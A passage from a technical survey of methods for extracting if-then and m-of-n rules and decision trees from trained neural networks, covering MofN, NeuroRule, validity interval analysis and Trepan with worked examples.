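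This result is impressive if the aim is to find the correct rules. But for Zhou's other aim, understanding the network, the weak connections that MofN removes also need explaining.

### Encouraging the weights to cluster

To apply MofN more widely, researchers had to handle hidden units that no expert had defined. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, added five such units to the splice-junction network, each covering a stretch of 20 nucleotides and starting with small random weights. The added units made both the network and the rules more accurate, but they were less likely than the original units to end up fully on or fully off. Towell and colleagues therefore sometimes had to make the units' logistic functions gradually steeper during training. Because the added units had no names, the rules referred to them by the stretch of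 DNA they covered.

Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, dropped the expert's rules entirely. They trained ordinary networks with soft weight-sharing, a technique that Nowlan and Hinton had developed to improve accuracy. It adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

cost = λE − Σᵢ log( Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(wᵢ) ).

Here E is the usual error on the training examples, and λ sets how much it counts. The second term models the weights as a mixture of several bell curves (Gaussians). The height of curve j at weight wᵢ is pⱼ(wᵢ), and πⱼ is that curve's share of the mixture. A weight adds little to this term if it is near the centre of a tall, narrow curve, and a lot if it is far from every curve.

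If one curve accounts for a weight, it pulls the weight towards its centre with a force equal to the distance between them divided by the curve's variance. A curve centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5 pulls a weight of 3.6 with a force of 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.25, the force rises to 6.4, so clusters tighten as they form. Training adjusts the curves along with the weights, so nobody has to decide in advance where the clusters should be. In the usual version, all the weights in the network share one set of curves. MofN needs clusters among the weights of each unit, so Craven and Shavlik gave every hidden and output unit its own five curves.

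Craven later reported results on promoters and on a five-class version of NETtalk, a text-to-speech task for English. The table gives averages over ten test sets.

| | NETtalk: accuracy | Rules | Conditions | Promoters: accuracy | Rules | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 87.0% | – | – | 92.1% | – | – |
| MofN with soft weight-sharing | 83.0% | 17.5 | 662 | 88.9% | 8.2 | 120 |
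| C4.5 rules | 79.9% | 233.5 | 467 | 86.5% | 23.2 | 47 |

MofN's rules were significantly more accurate than C4.5's in both tasks, but on NETtalk they were significantly less accurate than the network. The rules agreed with the network on 91.5% of test examples for NETtalk and 89.3% for promoters, slightly less often than the trees Trepan extracted from the same networks.

It is less clear whether the rules were easier to read than C4.5's. There were far fewer of them, but on NETtalk they averaged about 38 conditions each, compared with two for C4.5's. Few people could keep a rule with 38 weighted conditions in mind, even if the set had only 17 or 18 rules.

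Craven also ran MofN on networks trained without soft weight-sharing and was surprised that it worked almost as well. The results on promoters were essentially the same. On NETtalk, the rules were just as accurate (83.1%) but had about 108 more conditions in total, so the main benefit of soft weight-sharing was somewhat shorter rules on one task. These results also suggest that ordinary networks suited MofN better than Towell had found, at least on these two tasks.

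### Restricting what the units can do

Other researchers used training to control the activations of the units. Fu did this with steep sigmoids, but these can slow training because backpropagation adjusts a hidden unit's weights in proportion to the slope of its curve, and a steep curve is almost flat away from the threshold. At a total input of 2, a logistic curve five times steeper than usual has a slope more than 400 times smaller. This is a good reason to steepen the curve gradually, as Towell and colleagues did.

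Blasig (1993), in *GDS*, put the penalty on the weights and biases, and chose it so that training would reduce both the classification error and the error in converting the network to rules. According to Craven, Blasig's method pushes every weight towards −6, 0 or 6 and every bias towards an odd multiple of 3. With these values, and inputs of 0 or 1, a unit's total is always an odd multiple of 3. It is therefore at least 3 away from zero, so the activation is above 0.95 or below 0.05.

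Each unit is also automatically an m-of-n rule. If four inputs each have a weight of 6, a bias of −3 gives "at least 1 of 4", −9 gives "at least 2 of 4", and −21 gives "all 4". No search is necessary, because the bias determines m and the nonzero weights determine the conditions.

Setiono and Liu (1995), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, presented a method that did not require every hidden unit to be either on or off. They later named it NeuroRule. As Craven describes it, the method has four stages:

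1. Train the network with a penalty that shrinks the weights, and repeatedly remove connections it can do without.
2. Record each hidden unit's activations on the training examples and group them into a few clusters. Each cluster becomes one allowed value.
3. Retrain the network to compensate for this rounding.
4. Find rules that link the inputs to the hidden units' values, and those values to the output, using the training examples to guide the search.

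Allowing more than two activation values removes some of the errors that the binary-activation assumption causes. In the earlier example, the rule "if h1 or h2, then y" was wrong when both hidden units had an activation of 0.45. If clustering gives each unit the values 0, 0.45 and 1, the correct description is "y is true if either unit is at 1 or both are at 0.45".

The number of combinations still grows quickly, from nine for two hidden units with three values each to 59,049 for ten such units. Training examples guide the search through these combinations, but Craven points out that the search may then miss some of the rules. He judged that Setiono and Liu had shown that their method produced concise rules from networks with few hidden units.

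Setiono and Liu reported that their rules were comparable with those from decision trees in accuracy, number and average length, and preserved the high accuracy of the networks. Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, dealt with hidden units that still had too many inputs after pruning. The method trains and prunes a small new network whose outputs represent the hidden unit's possible values, and repeats this until every hidden unit has few inputs. On problems from molecular biology and signal processing, it produced reasonably compact rules with high accuracy. However, a new network may not reproduce its hidden unit exactly, so each split is another place where the rules can diverge from the original network.

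### Is it still the same network?

Craven objected that a network with a special architecture or training procedure is likely to have a different inductive bias from a standard one. If a standard network suits a task best, training a special network to be readable does not show how to get a readable model from the learner that performs best.

In the five-input unit, for example, x1 needs more weight than the other three conditions, but Blasig's restriction allows only weights of −6, 0 or 6, so the unit has to treat all four equally. Its closest approximation is "at least 3 of {x1, x2, x3, not x5}", which gives the wrong answer for two of the 32 inputs, those in which x1 is false and the other three conditions hold. If neither input is among the training examples, this rule fits the data perfectly and the error would go unnoticed during training. A network of such units would need an extra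 hidden unit to represent the original function.

The difference arguably doesn't matter if accuracy holds, at least for Zhou's first aim, an accurate model that people can read. Two results support this view: Setiono and Liu report little loss of accuracy, and Towell and Shavlik's promoter networks improved after a change in training. For this aim, Craven's objection has force only for tasks on which the special training makes the network less accurate, and researchers can measure whether it does.

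The reply fails if the aim is to understand an existing network, because equally accurate networks can make different predictions. On a task with two classes, two networks that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of the examples if they misclassify different ones. Rules with perfect fidelity to the retrained network would then have a fidelity of only 80% to the original.

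## Testing candidate rules against the whole network

A method that extracts rules mentioning only inputs and outputs can leave the network unchanged. The hidden units can then have graded activations, and nobody has to work out what each one stands for. But there are more candidate rules to search, and testing one is harder than adding up the weights into a single unit.

### A medical network and its rules

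Saito and Nakano (1988) developed one of the first methods of this kind for a medical diagnosis system. They trained a multilayer network on only 300 patients, and it diagnosed almost as well as a conventional expert system. They then compared what the network had learned with doctors' knowledge and proposed a way to extract rules from the network.

Craven describes their search as breadth-first. It starts with the rule that has no conditions, then tries every rule with one condition, then every rule with two, so it reaches general rules before specific ones. It continues after finding a valid rule because the aim is to find all, or at least most, of the most general valid rules.

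Saito and Nakano kept the search manageable in two ways. First, they limited the number of positive conditions in a rule, such as "x1", and separately the number of negated ones, such as "not x5". If a rule can have at most k conditions in total, the number of candidates is

C(n, 0) + 2·C(n, 1) + 4·C(n, 2) + … + 2^k·C(n, k).

The powers of two appear because each condition can be positive or negated. With 50 inputs, there are about 162,000 candidate rules with at most three conditions and about 1.1 billion with at most six.

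Second, they tried only combinations of conditions that occurred in the training examples. If no patient had both of two symptoms, the search skipped every rule that required both. This may skip few short rules, because three true-or-false features have only eight possible settings and 300 patients could easily include them all. It skips more of the longer rules, since ten features have 1,024 settings and 300 patients can cover less than a third of them. However, the resulting rules don't describe how the network classifies combinations missing from the training examples.

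To test a candidate, the program gives the network two inputs. In the first, only the features in the positive conditions are on. In the second, the features in the negated conditions are also on. The program accepts the rule if the network predicts the class for the first input but not for the second.

Craven's five-input unit, with weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, shows how this can go wrong. For the rule "if x1 and x2 and not x5, then y", the first test input gives a total of 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 and the second gives −3, so the program correctly accepts the rule. If the unit had a sixth input, x6, also with a weight of −4, neither total would change and the program would still accept the rule. But the rule would be wrong for two of the eight input combinations it covers. For example, when only x1, x2 and x6 are on, the total is −3 and y is false. The rule would need the extra condition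 "not x6".

Craven traced such errors to the limit on negated conditions. If a rule can have only one, the search never reaches the correct version. Raising the limit would let the search find the correct version, but the test would still accept the shorter rule, because the test never turns x6 on.

Tchoumatchenko and Ganascia (1994) avoided the search. Their training procedure pushes the weights towards −1, 0 or 1. Their program then uses the signs of the weights along each path from an input to an output to determine whether the input counts for a class, against it, or neither. Craven pointed out that the resulting rules may be only a rough approximation, because hidden units let features interact.

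### Testing a range of inputs at once

Gallant's test accepts only valid rules. It works with a range of possible activations for each unit instead of a single value. The rule fixes some of the inputs, and every other input can take any allowed value. From these ranges, the program calculates the lowest and highest total for each hidden unit, applies the activation function to both, and repeats the calculation for the output. If even the lowest output is high enough to predict the class, the rule holds for every input that meets its conditions.

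For a single unit, Gallant's test is the same worst-case sum as before. In a network with hidden units, it also handles graded activations. The rule "if h1 or h2, then y" failed earlier on an input that gave both hidden units an activation of 0.45, because each was treated as off. Gallant's test would use the value 0.45 for each, which gives the output's actual total of 0.4, so y is true.

The disadvantage is that the test can reject valid rules. Suppose a network has one true-or-false input, x, and two hidden units: h1 is on when x is true, and h2 is on when x is false. The output's total is

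h1 + h2 − 0.5.

Exactly one hidden unit is on at any time, so the total is always 0.5 and y is always true. But if the rule doesn't fix x, each hidden unit has a range from 0 to 1, and the output's total appears to range from −0.5 to 1.5. The test therefore cannot confirm that y is always true, only the two narrower rules "if x, then y" and "if not x, then y", because fixing x fixes both hidden units.

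The ranges show how active each hidden unit can be, but not which activations can occur together. Craven noted that this treats the hidden units as independent, although in most networks they are not.

### Validity interval analysis

Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, obtained tighter ranges by also working backwards from the output. His method, validity interval analysis, is a proof by contradiction. To test a rule that predicts y, the program supposes that the rule's conditions hold and y is nevertheless false, and then looks for a conflict:

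1. Give every unit an interval that its activation must lie in. The rule's conditions set the intervals for some of the inputs. The output's interval contains the activations that count as "not y", such as 0 to 0.5. All other units start with the full range from 0 to 1.
2. Convert the limits on each unit's activation into limits on its total. The logistic function always rises, so each activation corresponds to exactly one total. An activation of at most 0.5, for example, means a total of at most 0.
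3. Work forwards. For each unit in the next layer, find the lowest and highest totals that the constraints allow, and shrink the unit's interval if they are tighter than its current limits.
4. Work backwards. For each unit in the layer before, find the lowest and highest activations that the constraints allow, and shrink its interval in the same way.
5. Repeat this for all the layers until the intervals stop shrinking or a conflict appears.

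Steps 3 and 4 use linear programming, a standard way to find the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Step 2 is necessary because a limit on a unit's total is a linear constraint on the activations that feed into it, but a limit on the output of a logistic function is not.

The intervals never grow, and they lose only activations that the constraints exclude. If some unit has no possible activation left, no input can meet the rule's conditions and make y false, so the rule is valid. If the intervals stop shrinking and every unit still has a possible activation, the rule may be valid or invalid.

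This solves the example with h1 and h2. If y is false, then h1 + h2 is at most 0.5, so neither hidden unit can be above 0.5. Since h1 is not on, x is not true, and since h2 is not on, x is not false. These conclusions contradict each other, so y is always true. Gallant's test could not confirm this because it only works forwards.

A constraint can also involve several units at once. The program can therefore test whether one output is more active than all the others, which rules that treat each output as on or off could not express. It can also test m-of-n rules, because "at least 2 of {x1, x2, x3}" means that x1 + x2 + x3 is at least 2.

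Validity interval analysis requires an activation function that is continuous and always increasing, but it does not assume that hidden units are either on or off. That assumption is therefore a weakness of unit-by-unit extraction rather than of rule search in general. Rule search still has the separate problem of how many candidates there are to test, which a better test does not solve.

### General rules that the method misses

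Thrun's method can still fail to confirm a general rule, because it analyses one layer of weights at a time and keeps only an interval for each unit. Extending the last example to two inputs, x1 and x2, shows this. Each input has its own pair of hidden units, one on when the input is true and the other on when it is false. The output's total is the sum of all four hidden units minus 1.5. Two of the four are always on, so the total is always 0.5 and y is always true.

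Now suppose that y is false. The four activations add up to at most 1.5, but any one of them can still be anywhere from 0 to 1. No interval shrinks, so the method finds no conflict and cannot confirm that y is always true.

The method can confirm "if x1, then y". When x1 is true, its pair of hidden units contributes 1 to the sum, which leaves at most 0.5 for the other pair. Neither unit in that pair can then be on, so x2 would be neither true nor false, which is a conflict. The same argument confirms "if not x1, then y", so the method needs two rules where one would be enough.

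The difference grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten inputs, ten pairs of hidden units and 9.5 in place of 1.5, the method can confirm only rules that fix at least nine of the inputs. It then needs 512 rules, each with nine conditions, to describe a network whose answer never changes.

Thrun acknowledged that analysing the layers separately makes the intervals "overly careful". He suggested optimising over several layers at once, but warned that efficient methods for doing so might produce rules that do not describe the network accurately.

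### Growing rules for a robot arm

Thrun described two ways to generate candidate rules for the test. One starts from the most general conjectures, "everything is in the class" and "nothing is in the class". When the test fails to confirm a conjecture, the program splits it into narrower ones that together cover the same inputs.

The other way starts from a single input and the network's answer for it, which together form a valid rule that covers only one point. The program widens the rule's limits a little at a time and uses validity interval analysis to check each wider version. This suits continuous features, which have no finite list of conditions to try.

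Thrun used the second procedure on a robot arm with five joints. He trained a network on 8,192 examples to predict the position of the arm's tip, and its angle to the table, from the angles of the joints. In some joint settings the arm would hit the table, so he looked for rules that separated safe settings from unsafe ones. The network had only five hidden units and four outputs. (Thrun gives the number of inputs as four, but his rules refer to five joint angles, so this is probably a mistake.)

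One rule grew from a setting in which the joints were at 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20°:

if a2 ≤ 90.5° and a3 ≤ 27.3°, then safe.

Here a2 and a3 are the angles of the second and third joints. The program started with ten limits, an upper and a lower one for each joint, and removed eight of them. The finished rule covers 17.1% of all possible joint settings.

Thrun often found rules this general when he started well inside a class. The rules were much narrower near the boundary between safe and unsafe settings. His program kept picking random settings and grew a new rule whenever no existing rule covered the setting it had picked. The table gives the average results, counting rules for both classes.

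| Rules extracted so far | Share of settings covered by all of them together | Average share covered by each rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% | 9.79% |
| 100 | 47.8% | 2.59% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% | 1.20% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% | 0.335% |

The rules overlapped heavily. Without any overlap, the first ten would have covered almost 98% of the settings instead of 30.2%. The last 9,000 rules together added only 22.8 percentage points. (Thrun also writes that 11 rules were enough to cover more than half of the settings, which does not fit his table.)

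Every one of these rules is provably true of the network, so their fidelity is 100% wherever they apply. But no rule covers the other 15.6% of settings, and nobody could read 10,000 rules. Fidelity doesn't measure either problem. The proofs also don't show that the network is right. A rule for "safe" guarantees that the network predicts a safe position, but the arm could still hit the table if that prediction is wrong.

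Thrun attributed the gaps to the shape of the boundary. Each rule covers a box-shaped region, and no finite number of boxes can exactly fill a region with a curved edge. The test may also have made some rules narrower than necessary, because it can fail to confirm a valid wider version of a rule, and the rule then cannot be widened further.

Thrun reported that the method extracted compact descriptions of the correct concepts from networks trained on the MONKS problems, the artificial tasks that Towell and Shavlik also used. He took the networks' weights from earlier publications rather than training networks to be easy to read.

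### General but slow

Each test requires many runs of linear programming. With the unit counts Thrun gives for the robot arm, one pass forwards and backwards takes 36 runs, because the program finds a minimum and a maximum for nine units in each direction. It may need several passes to test one version of a rule, and it tests many versions as the rule grows. Thrun wrote that the intervals converged reasonably fast in all his experiments and that he had extracted rules from larger networks in a reasonable time. But he warned that searching the rule space without knowledge of the domain could be very slow.

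Craven judged validity interval analysis to be perhaps the most general of the methods he reviewed, because it accepts both discrete and continuous features and places few requirements on the network. But it scaled poorly because it lacked an efficient search procedure and often extracted rules that were too specific. He considered Alexander and Mozer's method efficient at searching large rule spaces but limited to discrete features and certain kinds of network.

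Thrun doubted that any technique would ever turn arbitrary networks into compact, accurate rules. "Neural networks are their own best description", he wrote. He was more hopeful about using his method on deep networks, where the errors of approximate methods can build up from layer to layer.

Neural-network verification, a later field, uses related bounds to prove statements about much larger networks. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied networks of ReLU units, which output their total if it is positive and zero otherwise. He proved that checking whether an if-then or m-of-n rule always holds for such a network is co-NP-complete. One counterexample refutes a rule, but no known algorithm can prove every valid rule in a reasonable time as networks grow. Many individual problems can still be solved. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International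 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for networks with up to 138 million parameters. The winning program combined bounds on activations with "branch and bound", which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one separately, much as splitting on x1 helped in the two-input example. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, including all 18 for the largest network, but only 38 of 60 in a set that deliberately included very hard problems. The 18 problems concerned changes to the pixels of particular images, which is far narrower than a rule about all possible inputs. One set of problems did cover every state of a control system within fixed bounds, but its networks had only about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

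## Learning a decision tree from a network's answers

Most of the methods described so far search a large set of possible rules and check each candidate. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated extraction as a learning problem instead. A learning algorithm usually has only a fixed set of examples, because finding the correct class of a new one takes an expert or an experiment. But when the aim is to learn how a trained network behaves, the network can supply the class of any input almost immediately.

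If a network has few enough possible inputs, a researcher can have it classify all of them and train an ordinary decision-tree learner on the results. This would work for the five-input unit, which has only 32 possible inputs, but Craven pointed out that few real problems are this small. Each promoter example is a DNA sequence of 57 nucleotides, and there are 4^57 (about 2 × 10^34) possible sequences of that length. The learner therefore has to select which inputs the network will classify.

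### Growing a rule from one example

The 1994 algorithm extracted conjunctive or m-of-n rules using subset queries. A subset query checks whether every input in a specified region of the input space belongs to a given class, which is the same as checking whether a rule is valid.

Subset queries let a learner turn a single example into a general rule. Suppose the five-input unit, with weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, receives an input in which x1, x2 and x4 are true and the others are false. The total is 1, so y is true. One valid rule is therefore "if x1 and x2 and not x3 and x4 and not x5, then y", which covers only this input. The learner can now try leaving out each condition in turn:

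- Without x1, the total could fall to −5, so the condition stays.
- Without x2, the total could fall to −3, so the condition stays.
- Without "not x3", the total is 1 or 5, so the condition can go.
- Without x4, the total doesn't change, so the condition can go.
- Without "not x5", the total could fall to −3, so the condition stays.

This leaves "if x1 and x2 and not x5, then y", one of the three rules that the searches found. Finding it took five queries, one for each feature. A unit with 50 inputs would take 50 queries per rule, while a search might have to go through 2^50 candidates. Craven and Shavlik reported that their method was more efficient than conventional searches. But the method still produces a long list when a network can only be described by many conjunctive rules.

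Craven's next algorithm, Trepan, uses membership queries instead of subset queries. A membership query is about a single input, so answering it only requires running the network once, and this works for almost any kind of learned model. Answering a subset query for a network with hidden units requires a method such as validity interval analysis, which might confirm only rules that are too specific.

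He also switched from rules to decision trees. As a list of rules grows, it becomes harder to find inputs that no rule covers. Thrun's rules for the robot arm had this problem. A tree predicts a class for every input from the start, so the learner only has to find the leaves that predict poorly. It can start with a one-leaf tree and refine it for as long as the user will accept a larger tree.

### The steps of Trepan

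A trepan is a surgical instrument for cutting a hole in the skull, and the name also stands for "trees parroting networks". Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced the algorithm, and Craven's thesis describes a slightly later version. It works as follows:

1. **Relabel the data.** Replace the class of each training example with the network's prediction.
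2. **Model the features.** Estimate how often each feature takes each of its values.
3. **Plant the tree.** Start with a single leaf that predicts the network's most common answer.
4. **Pick a leaf.** Choose the one where a split could improve the tree's fidelity most.
5. **Split it.** Find a test that separates the network's classes well, and create a new leaf for each outcome.
6. **Fill the new leaves.** Collect the training examples that reach each one. If there are fewer than a set minimum, generate more inputs that would reach it and have the network classify them. The leaf predicts the most common answer.
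7. **Repeat** from step 4 until every leaf seems to contain only one class or the tree reaches a size limit.

At the end, Trepan merges any branches that lead only to leaves with the same class, which simplifies the tree without changing its predictions.

Step 6 is the main difference from ordinary tree learners such as C4.5, which have fewer examples to work with further down the tree. If a learner starts with 400 examples and every test divides them evenly, only 12 or 13 remain at each node after five tests, and the choice of the next test may depend on chance. In their 1996 experiments, Craven and Shavlik made Trepan consider at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each test, however deep in the tree.

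### Generating inputs for the network to classify

Craven wanted Trepan's tree to match the network most closely where real examples are likely to occur, because he doubted that a small tree could match most networks equally well everywhere. Trepan could instead pick inputs uniformly from the whole input space, which he thought reasonable if the tree should be equally faithful everywhere.

Such inputs can be real examples, even ones whose true classes are unknown. Molecular biologists, for instance, had many uncharacterised DNA sequences. The inputs can also come from a simulator of the problem. If neither source is available, Trepan generates inputs from its model of the features.

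For a feature with separate values, the model is the frequency of each value in the training data. For a continuous feature, it is the average of many bell curves, one centred on each training value:

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1 / (σ√(2π))) e^(−(x − μⱼ)² / 2σ²).

Here m is the number of training examples, μⱼ is the feature's value in example j, and σ is the width of each curve. Trepan sets σ to 1/√m, so each curve is 0.1 wide with 100 examples and 0.01 wide with 10,000. Drawing from this model is the same as picking a training value at random and shifting it by a small random amount.

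The generated input must also pass every test on the path to its leaf. Tests on a single feature only narrow that feature's range. After "x1 > 0.4", for example, Trepan draws x1 from the values above 0.4. There are several ways to pass an m-of-n test, so Trepan picks conditions at random, favouring the more probable ones, and imposes them one by one until the test is satisfied.

Craven gives an example in which x1 is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 1 and x2 is true half of the time. The input has to pass the test "at least 1 of {x1 < 0.6, x2}". The first condition has a probability of 1/3 and the second 1/2. Trepan imposes one of them, chosen in proportion to these probabilities, so it imposes "x1 < 0.6" in 40% of cases and x2 in the other 60%. It then draws the values that are still undetermined.

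He writes that the results follow the joint distribution of the features, given that the constraints hold. This isn't quite right, because the procedure favours inputs that pass a test by more than they need to. Both conditions hold in 40% of the inputs that Trepan generates here, but the figure would be 25% if it drew inputs freely and kept only those that passed the test.

Trepan also doesn't allow a feature to appear in two m-of-n tests on the same path. Otherwise, finding an input that passes all the tests could become a satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. Craven added that the restriction makes trees easier to read, because people don't have to work out how tests that share a feature interact.

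### Pregnant men

Trepan draws each feature separately, so it can combine values that never occur together. Suppose half of the patients in a data set are men and 10% of all patients are pregnant. Separate draws make 5% of the generated patients pregnant men. The network's training data included no such patients, so its predictions for them are close to arbitrary, but Trepan gives these predictions the same weight as any others. It may then use one of its limited number of tests to describe how the network classifies these patients.

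Trepan reduces this problem by making new estimates as the tree grows. After a test for sex, for example, it can base the estimates for the men's branch on men alone, so the estimated probability of pregnancy there falls to zero. But estimates from few examples are unreliable, so Trepan uses the new ones only if at least one feature's distribution has changed significantly since the last estimates made higher in the tree. It checks this with a chi-squared test for discrete features and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous ones. Testing more features raises the chance of a false alarm, so Trepan uses a stricter threshold when there are more of them. With 50 features and an overall significance level of 0.05, each test has to reach 0.001.

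If 200 men reach the branch, the old estimates predict 20 pregnancies among them. Finding none is very unlikely by chance, so Trepan uses the new estimates. If only 20 men reach it, the old estimates predict two pregnancies, and finding none has a p-value of about 0.14. Unless some other feature has changed enough, Trepan keeps the old estimates and continues to generate inputs that describe pregnant men. Unrealistic inputs are therefore most likely deep in the tree, where few training examples remain and Trepan relies most on generated ones.

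### Choosing a test

Trepan compares tests by information gain, which measures how much a test reduces uncertainty about the network's answer. If the network predicts y for a share p of the inputs, the uncertainty (or entropy) is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 when the classes are evenly split and 0 when there is only one class. A test's gain is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy of its branches, weighted by the number of inputs in each.

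The search for an m-of-n test starts with the best single condition. It then adds one condition at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. For example, it can move from "at least 2 of {x1, x2}" to "at least 2 of {x1, x2, x3}" or "at least 3 of {x1, x2, x3}". The table shows the gain of several tests on the five-input unit if all 32 input combinations are equally likely. The unit's output y is true for eight of them.

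| Test | Inputs that pass | y true among those that pass | y true among the rest | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 | 16 | 6 | 2 | 0.062 |
| x1 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0.311 |
| at least 2 of {x1, x2} | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.298 |
| at least 2 of {x1, x2, x3} | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0.311 |
| at least 3 of {x1, x2, x3, not x5} | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0.586 |

The best single condition is x1, and no single addition improves on it. Hill climbing, which follows only the best test so far, would stop there. If the search also keeps the runner-up, "at least 2 of {x1, x2}", it can extend that to "at least 2 of {x1, x2, x3}" and then reach the last test in the table, which has almost twice the gain. All the inputs that fail this last test make y false. Among those that pass, testing x1 separates the eight that make y true from the two that make it false. These two tests therefore describe the unit exactly, and the search can find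 them using only the unit's answers.

The 1996 paper used hill climbing, while the thesis version used beam search, keeping the best two tests at each step. Craven's reason for this was different from the one above. A condition and its opposite have the same gain, and he thought that starting with x1 would make it impossible to find a test such as "at least 2 of {not x1, not x2, not x3}". But "at least 2 of {x1, x2, x3}" divides the inputs the same way, with the two branches swapped, so the second place in the beam is more useful for a runner-up that divides them differently.

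There are so many possible additions to a test that some will increase the gain by chance, so Trepan accepts one only if a chi-squared test shows that the new test divides the inputs significantly differently from the old one. Once it has built a test, it tries removing each condition and drops those that don't contribute to the gain. For continuous features, it considers only thresholds between training examples of different classes, because the gain is always highest at one of these.

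### Expanding one leaf

Ordinary tree learners usually finish one branch before moving to the next. The order makes little difference to them because they keep splitting until every branch meets the stopping rule. Trepan may reach its size limit first, so it starts with the leaf N for which

reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N))

is largest. Here reach(N) is the estimated share of all inputs that end up at N, and fidelity(N) is the share of those for which the tree and the network agree. The product is the share of all inputs that reach N and get the wrong prediction, where "wrong" means different from the network's.

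Suppose a network trained on 400 patients diagnoses a disease, and the tree so far has three leaves:

| Leaf | Prediction | Reach | Fidelity | Reach × (1 − fidelity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | healthy | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.018 |
| B | disease | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.060 |
| C | healthy | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.045 |

The last column adds up to 0.123, so the tree disagrees with the network on 12.3% of inputs. Leaf C has the lowest fidelity, but so few inputs reach it that improving leaf B could help more.

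Of the 400 training patients, 120 reach B. Trepan has already generated another 880 to bring the sample to 1,000, and the network predicts disease for 800 of them. The entropy is H(0.8) = 0.722. Now suppose that the best test is "at least 2 of {fever, rash, over 60}", with these results:

- 700 patients pass, and the network predicts disease for 680 of them.
- 300 patients fail, and the network predicts disease for 120 of them.

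The entropy is 0.187 among those who pass and 0.971 among those who fail. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.187 + 0.3 × 0.971 = 0.422, so the gain is 0.300.

Leaf B becomes a test with two new leaves. The "pass" leaf predicts disease. Its reach is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and its prediction differs from the network's for 20 of the 700 patients, so its product is 0.006. The "fail" leaf predicts healthy. Its reach is 0.09 and its fidelity is 0.60, so its product is 0.036. The two products add up to 0.042, compared with 0.060 for B, so the tree's estimated fidelity rises from 87.7% to 89.5%. The next leaf to expand is C.

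The figures for the new leaves would differ slightly in practice because Trepan draws fresh samples for them. If 85 of the 120 training patients pass the test and 35 fail, it generates 915 new patients for the first leaf and 965 for the second.

### Deciding when to stop

Trepan doesn't split a leaf that appears to contain only one class. A few identical answers from the network are weak evidence for this, so Trepan requires a sample of answers large enough to show, with confidence 1 − α, that at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs reaching the leaf belong to the class. The user sets the tolerance ε and the significance level α.

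Craven derives the sample size from a standard confidence interval for a proportion. If all m inputs in the sample belong to the same class, the interval's lower limit simplifies to

m / (m + z²),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. Setting this equal to 1 − ε and solving for m gives

m = z²(1 − ε) / ε.

With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, z is 2.326 and

m = 5.41 × 0.95 / 0.05 ≈ 102.8,

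so 103 identical answers are enough. Trepan can stop asking as soon as one answer differs, because the leaf then isn't pure and remains a candidate for splitting.

The interval is an approximation. If the true share were exactly 95%, the chance of 103 identical answers would be about 0.5%, well below the 1% allowed. The 1996 experiments set both ε and α to 0.05, for which the formula gives 52 answers. The chance of 52 identical answers from a leaf that is 95% pure is about 7%, slightly more than the intended 5%.

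A large minimum sample makes the purity requirement stricter. In the thesis version, Trepan collects the minimum sample for each new leaf before testing its purity. If the minimum is 1,000, all 1,000 answers have to be identical, which corresponds to a purity of at least 99.5% with 99% confidence.

The user can also limit the number of tests in the tree. In 1996, Craven and Shavlik set this limit at 15, the number in a full tree with four levels of tests. Trepan adds one test at a time, producing a series of larger and larger trees. Given a separate validation set, it returns the tree in this series that agrees with the network most often.

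The standard learners C4.5 and CART grow a tree that is too large and prune it afterwards, because a test that seems useless may make a later test useful. Suppose a network predicts a disease when a patient has exactly one of two symptoms, and each symptom occurs independently in half of the patients. Neither symptom alone helps to predict the network's answer, so a learner that tests one symptom at a time might stop too soon. Craven reported that Trepan didn't seem to have this problem in practice, and suggested that m-of-n tests were part of the reason. In this example, the test "at least 1 of the two symptoms" has a gain of 0.311, because the network never predicts the disease for patients with neither symptom.

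### What it costs, and what it cannot guarantee

The work needed to expand a leaf grows roughly with the square of the number of features, not exponentially. With 50 true-or-false features, there are 100 possible conditions, since each feature can appear as it stands or negated. If Trepan keeps two tests and can extend each in two ways, it has at most 400 new tests to consider at each step. Trying them all on 1,000 inputs takes 400,000 checks. Even if the search continued until it had added every condition, it would need only about 40 million checks, compared with 7.2 × 10^23 possible conjunctive rules.

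A larger network makes each query slower but doesn't add candidates. A tree with 15 two-way tests has 31 nodes, including its leaves, so with a minimum sample of 1,000 at each node, the network classifies at most about 31,000 inputs.

Limiting a tree's size can lower its fidelity, because a faithful tree may have to be enormous. Suppose a network predicts y when an odd number of its 20 inputs are on. Changing any one input changes the answer, so a faithful tree with one condition per test needs 2^20 leaves, or more than a million. With a limit of 15 tests, Trepan would quickly return a small tree with low fidelity.

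Trepan doesn't use the network's weights or hidden units, so it doesn't require units that are fully on or off, a particular activation function, or a particular training method. Craven and Shavlik noted that the model doesn't even have to be a neural network. It could be a committee of classifiers that vote on the answer.

Trepan does not provide the kind of proof that validity interval analysis does, because each leaf in its tree only summarises the network's answers to a sample of inputs. If the network's answer differs from the leaf's for one in every thousand inputs that reach it, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 includes none of those inputs. So the user cannot tell from the tree whether it agrees with the network about a particular patient.

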